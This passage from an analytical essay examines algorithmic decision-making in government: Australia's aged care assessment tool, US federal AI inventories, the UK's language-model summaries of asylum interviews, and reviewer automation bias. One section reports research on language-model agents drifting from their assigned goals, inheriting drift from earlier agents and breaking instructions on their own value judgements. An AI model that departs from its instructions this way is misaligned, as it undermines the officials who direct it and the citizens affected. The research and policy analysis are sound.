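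Some of the most worrying findings concern the department's oversight of assessments. The department had awarded five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion to the organisations that carry them out. It did not enforce the contracts' quality controls or check that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications. It also made too little use of complaints to find faults. When nobody can override an algorithm, its results depend entirely on the answers it receives, so the department should have supervised the interviews more closely after removing the override.

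Assessors may also be tempted to do what Colorado's caseworkers did and adjust an answer when they expect the result to be wrong. No one has counted how often this happens, but if it is common, the recorded answers will be as unreliable for an audit as Colorado's files were.

Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". It runs on written rules that the department could have published at any time, whereas the phrase usually describes models that even their makers cannot explain. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before his report. He welcomed the release but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

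Anderson did not test the algorithm's clinical results or estimate how many people had received an incorrect outcome. Orange City Life writes that many outcomes were inappropriate, but an investigation of this kind could not measure that. Social Mag describes one complaint in the report, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite considerable needs. The case is disturbing, but other families may have had the opposite experience and no reason to complain to the ombudsman.

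### Three ways to bring a human back

In June the opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore assessors' power to override the tool. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) describes the bill as a reversal of one of the government's more important aged care reforms. The article reports that the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment.

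The Senate passed the bill although the governing Labor Party voted against it. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae then promised that the government would introduce its own mechanism. Aged Care Insite later reported that the bill had stalled as Labor moved to shut down debate.

The government announced its review route on 16 October, ten days before the Ombudsman's report, and expects it to start in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority rules, due to be published and tabled in Parliament in the first half of 2027. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, acknowledged that the system "isn't always getting it right". Anderson had proposed a new power to replace results, but the department replied only that it had noted the recommendation, and pointed to its own,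 narrower process.

| | Who could change the result | When | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruston's bill | The assessor | When clinical judgement indicates that the tool is wrong | Passed by the Senate, then stalled |
| Ombudsman's proposal | The official with legal power to make the assessment decision | When the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests | Noted by the department |
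| Government's route | The department, after a referral | In exceptional circumstances | Expected in January 2027 |

Whether an error counts as ordinary or exceptional could affect many people. Suppose the algorithm gives 5 of every 100 people too little. Four are placed one level too low, and the fifth is in obvious danger. The government's route might help the fifth. The other four each lose at least A$5,300 a year, but their circumstances are not exceptional, especially if the algorithm regularly makes the same mistake. Anderson doubted that the route would be enough.

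Letting assessors override the tool's results would bring back some of the inconsistency that the government wanted to remove. But the department could limit this by asking assessors to give written reasons, comparing how often each of them overrides, and having a second clinician check a random sample. Frequent overrides for the same kind of patient would show where the rules need changing. At present the department loses that information, because assessors who disagree with a result have no formal way to record a better one.

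In late November a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law. One of the 19 recommendations in its interim report on Support at Home would let a human intervene at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Senators argued that the two algorithms often underestimate need and create artificial scarcity. The committee's chair, Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens, accused the system of rationing care.

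The waiting list partly supports the charge of rationing, though it doesn't prove that the algorithms are the cause. At the end of June, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages, while over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help. Another member of parliament, Rebekha Sharkie, said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and cited industry figures suggesting that providers could have served 30,000 more people. Rae blamed the underspending on providers' limited capacity. If he is right, raising people's levels would not get them more care until providers had more workers.

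### What foreign safeguards would have caught

The European, British and Canadian rules do not bind Australia, but it is still possible to ask what each would have done.

| Safeguard | Would it cover the tool? | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Probably, since the assessor cannot change the result | A law authorising the decision would have to protect applicants |
| British law since 2026 | Probably, for the same reason | Notice, human intervention and a way to contest the result |
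| Canada's directive | Yes | A published assessment and, at the higher levels, a human final decision |
| EU AI Act, once its duties apply | Perhaps not, because people wrote the rules | Oversight by someone able to reverse the output |

The first two answers depend on what counts as taking part in a decision. If it means being able to affect the outcome by judging it, the qualified professional who sees each applicant takes no part, because her work ends before the decision begins. The European and British protections would then probably apply. The department could argue that she is involved because she spends far longer with each applicant than the official who confirms a refusal in 20 seconds. If the system had an override that managers discouraged everyone from using, it could again be unclear whether the protections apply.

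Canada's directive comes closest to what this case needed. It would have required the department to assess the system before launch, and to leave the final decision to a human if the assessment placed the system at level III. A department determined to remove the override could still try to score its system at level II.

Australia already had several safeguards. People could seek a review, and hundreds did. Freedom of information law brought out internal emails. The contracts contained quality controls, which the department did not enforce. After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions get a route to review and a plain explanation, and that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Anderson found that the department had complied with neither recommendation. The government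 is partly responsible for the lack of a monitor, because a single department could not easily have set up an independent one, but the department could have published its rules on the first day.

Two stages of accountability, questioning and judgement, worked much better than they had during Robodebt. Members of parliament asked about the override within about three months of the launch, and the Ombudsman reached a highly critical conclusion within a year. In 2017 the same office had cleared Robodebt after officials misled it. Information came late and was incomplete. Consequences are the weak stage so far, because the Ombudsman can only recommend, the bill has stalled, and a finding that a department acted unreasonably does not by itself change any older person's funding.

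It is harder to say whether the assessment system has drifted from its stated purpose of helping people stay at home. The procedure rewards giving the same result for the same answers. There is no measure of how accurate assessors were when they could override results, or of how accurate the algorithm is now, so nobody can tell whether the gap between procedure and purpose has widened. There is stronger evidence of goal displacement, because the department kept defending consistency after clinicians objected that consistent results could be wrong, and it had not collected the evidence on people's needs that could have answered them. Someone who believes controlling costs was always part of the purpose would see a difficult compromise instead, but would have to explain why the department presented the tool as a way to allocate care fairly.

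### A general law and a disability bill

Australia has been working on general rules for automated decisions since Robodebt. The government accepted the Royal Commission's proposal for a legal framework in 2023 and consulted on it from November 2024. In July 2026, the iTnews article *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported a further federal step towards regulation. The Ombudsman's findings three months later show that this work had changed little for aged care.

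The same article covers a bill that would allow software to make "evaluative determinations" in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with disabilities. Unlike checking an applicant's age, these decisions require somebody to weigh her circumstances, for instance to decide whether a form of support is reasonable for her. Citron had wanted to keep software out of such decisions. Letting software make them would go beyond Robodebt, which at least tried to calculate a quantity that the law had defined.

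Supporters can reply that human planners also reach different answers for similar people. Critics are already treating the disability and aged care schemes as one problem. Weisenberger warned in August that removing humans from disability decisions would damage people's lives (*Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, 2026), and wrote in November that unaccountable algorithms were judging disability and aged care needs (*The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health*, 2026). Both articles are polemical, and the aged care evidence supports the complaint about accountability better than it supports a prediction of how many people will be harmed.

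From 10 December 2026, a 2024 amendment to Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to say in their privacy policies if they use personal information in software that makes significant decisions or does something substantially and directly related to making them. An agency therefore cannot avoid the duty by having an official sign at the end. The policy must describe the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. An applicant for home care could learn from it that an algorithm uses her answers, but not why those answers put her at level 4.

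## 2023 to 2026: language models and agents in public offices

Agencies that use language models have mostly let officials keep the power to decide, unlike Australia's aged care system, in which assessors interview the applicant but cannot change the result. The models have mostly changed what officials read before deciding. They summarise files, search policy documents, draft letters and answer questions from staff. Agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, still appear more often in officials' plans than in published results.

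### What the American inventory counts

The United States publishes a yearly inventory of AI uses in its civilian agencies. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase over the previous year at 105 per cent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 per cent because it starts from a higher total for 2024. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The Small Business Administration had used machine learning since at least 2021 but did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

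The entries range from ideas to finished systems. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 as deployed or piloted, and lists summarisation and chatbots among the common uses. GAO compared the inventories of 11 agencies and found that their use of generative AI, which includes language models, rose ninefold between 2023 and 2024, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026).

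Agencies must report how they test and monitor any AI use they class as *high-impact*, and how people can appeal. There were 445 such uses in 2025, and Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required information for more than 85 per cent of those already deployed. The category is also narrower than its 2024 equivalent, which covered software that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. It now covers only software whose output is the principal basis for an outcome. Agencies removed 32 uses from the category, more than half of them because the software was not the principal basis for a decision. A model that summarises a file will seldom count as the principal basis for a decision, however much it affects what the official knows.

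Most figures on the benefits of these tools come from users' own estimates. The Department of Veterans Affairs has an internal chatbot with over 95,000 users, who report saving two to three hours a week. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026), a State Department official said that department's chatbot saved about two hours a week. Neither figure measures what staff did with the time.

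Veterans Affairs also has a separate system that supports decisions on disability claims. FedTech credits it with helping to cut the average processing time from 141 days to 81. The department reported that 94 per cent of its decisions on individual issues were accurate, but only 83 per cent of its decisions on whole claims. The figures can differ because one claim can raise several issues. If a claim raises three issues and each has an independent 94 per cent chance of a correct decision, the chance that all three are correct is 83 per cent (0.94³). Without figures from before the system was introduced, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell as decisions got faster. But a department that publicises the 94 per cent figure will look more accurate than it is in its claimants' experience.

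### Britain's asylum summaries

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, published a more informative evaluation of AI in its asylum decisions. Officials deciding claims read interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. A language model now summarises the transcripts, and a second tool finds and summarises the ministry's reports on applicants' home countries. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots between May and December 2024, in which officials with and without the tools logged their cases.

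| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Measured effect on decision quality | None | None |

The result on decision quality is weaker than it looks because specialists read every interview summary before an official saw it and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. Quality assessors then checked a sample of decisions and upheld a similar share in both groups. The pilot therefore tested what officials do with summaries that have passed an expert check, and could not show what they do with bad ones.

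None of the 11 officials interviewed about the summaries felt that a summary had influenced their decision. People may not notice such an influence, which is why experiments on automation bias record what participants do. The designers wanted to keep the tool simple, so the pilot summaries did not include references to the transcript. An official who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source.

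The ministry gave the policy search tool to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025 and the summarisation tool to all caseworkers in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. The group found that the ministry's specialists had checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced from April to July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. The group wants the tools suspended, so it has a reason to stress their faults, but the ministry could answer the report by publishing its checks. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth 2026), from a personal newsletter, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22 per cent) failed. It is unclear how serious a fault had to be to count as a failure.

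A check of 0.3 per cent of cases can still give a useful estimate of the error rate, because precision depends mainly on the number of cases checked and how the checkers pick them. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate was probably between 17 and 28 per cent, well above the pilot's 9 per cent. A sample of this size is large enough to warn the ministry about its tool, but it doesn't help the other claimants, whose summaries no specialist read.

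The two sides disagree about whether the summary is part of the decision. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister responsible, describes it as an aid that cannot decide a claim. On this view a faulty summary matters little, because the official still has the transcript. A legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group, and quoted by the immigration law information service EIN, stresses that both tools create new text for the official to consider instead of just indexing the existing sources. Illingworth goes further and writes that the summary is what the official reads. The minister is right if most officials check the summary against the transcript, but if they read only the summary, the model has become part of the decision, regardless of the rules. The time savings don't show which is happening, since officials could have saved 23 minutes by finding their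 place faster or by reading less.

A language model may also summarise a claimant's case on appeal. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, immigration judges have had training in a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot that summarises the evidence, lists the disputed issues and fills in decision templates. The judges may not use it for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their judgments. They have 104,400 asylum appeals waiting. If the tribunal's summary leaves out the same awkward detail as the ministry's, the appeal will be less independent than it appears. There is no evidence yet on how often that happens.

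### When approving a draft replaces judging a case

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) starts from Chinese history to explain how an official can keep the formal power to decide but lose most of the actual control. In 1380 a Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister so that he alone would decide. But no emperor could read all the petitions from the provinces, so secretaries attached a proposed reply to each one, which the emperor approved or rewrote in red ink. Approving a reply took a brushstroke, while rejecting it meant going back to the petition and writing a new one. The secretaries' drafts usually became the decisions, even though the secretaries had no formal power to decide. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, the messengers who carried military reports had gained similar influence by choosing which reports reached the throne first.

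Language models can select documents for an official, summarise them and draft a reply. To check the draft properly, the official has to repeat the work that the agency bought the software to avoid. An official who rejects a correct draft also takes the blame alone, while one who approves a wrong draft can blame the system. Niu argues that these incentives make it rational to rely on the draft, so that even conscientious officials would come to approve drafts without exercising their own judgement.

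Merton described officials who became attached to a rule, but Niu's official need not have any such attachment and may simply have 30 drafts to clear in a morning. The mechanism is closer to Lipsky's account of officials who take shortcuts to cope with too many cases, except that the shortcut is now a fluent draft that looks finished.

Niu proposes three signs that this has happened: outsiders find it harder to reconstruct the evidence behind a decision, officials see fewer options when they decide, and people find it harder to contest the result. The British summaries partly fit the first and third. The pilot version had no references to the transcript. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, as Illingworth notes, but nobody tells them that a summary exists. Whether officials see fewer options is unknown. The Home Office could find out by giving officials closed cases with altered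 summaries and counting how many officials notice the changes.

The paper's statistical evidence is much less direct. It uses data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 to test whether a country's digitisation of public services predicts whether a public database records any AI failure there in the following year. In 80 observations, more digitisation went with a lower chance of a recorded failure, though only weakly significantly (p < 0.10). The estimate implies that a rise of 0.1 on the digitisation index, which runs from 0 to 1, lowers that chance by about 10 percentage points. A second method gave a clearer result but could use only six of the countries. Digitisation did not predict how many failures the database recorded per inhabitant.

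Niu reads this as a sign that digital administrations absorb their failures before the public hears of them, but concedes that it could equally mean they are safer. The database also includes AI incidents that involve only private companies, and the index measures online services, which need not use language models. The figures are therefore compatible with Niu's mechanism but are only a weak test of it.

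Niu also uses Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair as examples of harm that went unnoticed for years. Neither case involved text drafted by a language model, and the paper overstates the Dutch risk model's part in the harm.

### Fewer errors and weaker review

Suppose an agency decides a million cases a year. A language model drafts each decision and an official reviews it. The first model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and reviewers catch 30 per cent of its errors. A later version is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch 10 per cent of its errors.

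| | Wrong drafts | Caught by reviewers | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early tool | 50,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Better tool | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Better tool after an unnoticed fault | 50,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 |

The better tool prevents wrong decisions for 26,000 people every year, and refusing it to preserve reviewers' skills would do those people a serious injustice. By the four questions from the invented benefit office, this agency has not drifted, and the gap between its purpose and its conduct has narrowed by nearly three quarters.

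The agency has still become worse at correcting its own mistakes. In the last row, a change in the law or a faulty update raises the tool's error rate back to 5 per cent. The same reviewers now let through 45,000 wrong decisions, 10,000 more than with the early tool. Once the tool's error rate passes about 3.9 per cent, more wrong decisions get through than at the start.

Even diligent reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors become rarer. An official who reads 40 drafts a day would meet two wrong ones a day from the early tool, but only two a week from the better one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2005 laboratory study of visual search. People missed about 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Finding an object in a picture differs from spotting a false sentence in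 a summary, so these figures do not carry over, and the fall from 30 to 10 per cent in the example is invented. But a fall in the catch rate is plausible, and an agency that counts only its wrong decisions would not notice it.

### Whether agents keep to their instructions

An agent's work is harder to review than a draft, which can be compared with a file, because the agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone checks them. Researchers use the term *goal drift* for an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned objective during a long task. The term describes one program in one task and does not show whether the organisation running the program has drifted from its purpose.

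In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues measured how far agents strayed from their assigned goals. Each agent managed investments in a simulated stock market, with a goal set in its instructions, and then came under pressure to pursue a competing goal. In some runs, the agent pursued another objective first and then had to return to its main one. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (very roughly 75,000 words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift was correlated with the models' growing tendency to repeat patterns from the record of the task as that record lengthened.

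Those models date from 2024. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Achyutha Menon and colleagues tested newer models in the same simulated market and found that they largely kept to their goals, even under deliberate pressure. But when a model continued the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, it often drifted in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A first test in a simulated emergency room gave similar results.

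*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Magnus Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents broke an instruction more often when it conflicted with values that models hold strongly, such as privacy. If a public agency's software did this, a citizen might welcome it in a particular case, but the software would still be departing from its instructions for reasons that no legislature or manager had approved.

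The result on inherited drift is probably the most relevant to public offices, where successive workers handle the same file for years. An agent that took over a Colorado benefits file would have found fictitious entries that caseworkers had made to get past the software, and might have treated them as normal practice. It would then have had something like a habit, without the feelings Merton thought habit required. However, all three studies used simulations, and nobody has published a comparable measurement from a working agency.

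Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, wants agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", Will reports. He would let them run without a person only on closely monitored networks. Such limits can stop an agent from opening a database it doesn't need, but they are less useful when a permitted action is harmful. If the invented benefit office lets an agent close incomplete files, and the agent's screen shows a growing queue, it can refuse sick applicants early without exceeding its permissions.

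### Do institutions listen because they need people?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens if such replacements succeed. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without them. A government needs workers who pay taxes, soldiers who obey and officials who process files. All of them can refuse, leave, or do the work slowly and badly. As AI takes over more of the work, a government depends less on their cooperation and so has less reason to keep them content.

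This can happen without any system seeking power or anyone intending it. Each employer replaces people because the software is cheaper or better, and one that holds back loses ground to competitors. The effects then reinforce each other. For example, firms that need few workers can use their wealth to influence the law, which can then make it easier to do without workers. People might keep the vote but find that it changes little. The usual comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and often give them less say.

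Within a single agency, the argument concerns officials who get in the way, such as the Colorado caseworkers who made false entries or Sandra Palmen, who wrote a memo on the Dutch parents. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) gives a related reason to value such people. It draws on research that traces an agency's stability to the variety of its officials' moral outlooks, because officials who differ correct one another and some question orders. A more capable program cannot replace this variety, and using one program for every case could remove it.

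Officials may never have provided much protection. Weber's ideal civil servant carries out orders he disagrees with as if he agreed with them, and many real civil servants have come close. Robodebt and the Dutch recoveries both continued despite internal warnings. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that the need for people is one of several sources of responsiveness, and these cases do not refute that. But the cases suggest that removing the need for people would do less harm in some agencies than in others.

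Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the forecast itself. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, whose effects took decades because organisations change slowly. They expect people to remain in control and to spend a growing share of their work directing and supervising AI systems. They argue that people can keep control without approving every action, by using audits, monitoring and restricted permissions.

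The American inventory partly supports them, since nearly 60 per cent of the uses with available information were still in a pilot or an earlier stage. Brookings attributes slow adoption to procurement, budgets and a cautious culture. The British summaries spread faster, going from the second phase of a pilot to every asylum caseworker in about eighteen months. Offices can add a tool that produces text to their existing work without much reorganisation.

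Their prediction about supervision seems less likely to hold in government. Rojas called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because his department no longer has the staff or the contract support. A Customs and Border Protection official at the same event defended human involvement. FedTech reports that the GAO warned that the US tax authority had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. An agency under pressure to save money can cut supervisors along with clerks, so governments may not use the time that slow adoption gives them to build up supervision.

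AI could help outsiders as much as it helps agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes an American air quality rulemaking that took three years to change one number. The agency had to deal with 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Few judges or legislators can examine a record like that, but with a language model they could quickly search it for the assumptions that matter. If this works, an institution could become easier to hold to account even as it employs fewer people. But the overseers would then be reading summaries too, with the same temptation to approve them, and understanding the record doesn't help a court or parliament that cannot impose consequences.

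### Keeping officials answerable

Schmitz and Bryson argue that when nobody can say who is responsible for what an AI system does, it is because somebody designed the software or the organisation that way, and that this is avoidable. They would require clear lines of human accountability, and would introduce AI only where it harms neither an agency's legitimacy nor its long-term stability. They also want the people who work with a system to be able to verify that it functions correctly. The pilot version of the British summaries did poorly on the last requirement, and adding page references would be an easy improvement.

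Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, thinks reviewers come too late in the process. By the time an official sees an output, others have already decided what the system should optimise and which data it may use. Santoro wants elected bodies and agencies to make those decisions before deployment, set conditions that force a pause, and write both into contracts with suppliers. A rule against averaging yearly incomes would have stopped Robodebt before launch. A rule that prevents a model from leaving an important sentence out of a summary is harder to write. Santoro's main illustration, a city run by agents, is invented. In one of the real examples, Allegheny County's risk score, staff at the end of the process did correct some errors.

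Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each model's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, which courts could examine. If an update in effect changed the rule the model applies, the agency would have to follow a legal procedure, much as it does when it changes a regulation. This addresses the risk that a supplier's update to a language model could change the outcome of the same file even though the law has stayed the same. Contractors were involved in 72 per cent of the deployed American uses for which Brookings had information on development.

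Courts would also defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. This deference is riskier because an audit can measure the wrong thing. AFDC's quality control, for example, was thorough but penalised states only for paying too much.

One simpler check on officials' own decisions is to audit how often they agree with the machine. In the example of a million cases, reviewers accept 99.9 per cent of the better tool's drafts, but even perfect reviewers would accept 99 per cent. High agreement therefore does not prove rubber-stamping, and a target for disagreement would only encourage officials to reject good drafts. The audit is informative if experienced officials decide a random sample of cases again from the full file, without seeing the draft. For 5,000 cases at two hours each, that takes 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff for a year.

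Even this sample would contain only about 50 wrong drafts, of which reviewers had caught five, too few to measure their catch rate precisely. An agency could learn more by planting errors, much as airport security adds images of weapons to scans of harmless bags. If it planted mistakes in 200 drafts, reviewers with a 30 per cent catch rate would find about 60 and those with a 10 per cent rate about 20. The agency would have to intercept the planted drafts before they reached applicants, and staff might resent the test, but it would reveal a decline in the catch rate that the count of wrong decisions conceals.

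The other check is to make officials write down their reasons. Niu suggests that in high-risk cases the software should block approval until the official has asked for more evidence, inspected the sources or explained why the draft is right. Niu also suggests that systems log the documents they retrieved but left out, and pair each draft with an argument against it. For an agency that decides a million cases a year, five minutes of writing per decision would take about 83,000 hours, the work of some 50 people, so the agency might require written reasons only for refusals or for a random share of cases.

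Written reasons are also easy to fake, because an official can ask a language model for them. The order of work therefore matters more than the length of the reasons. If an official records a provisional view before opening the model's draft, an auditor can later compare that view with the final decision. If the official changes their view in nearly every case where it differs from the draft, the auditor can ask them why.
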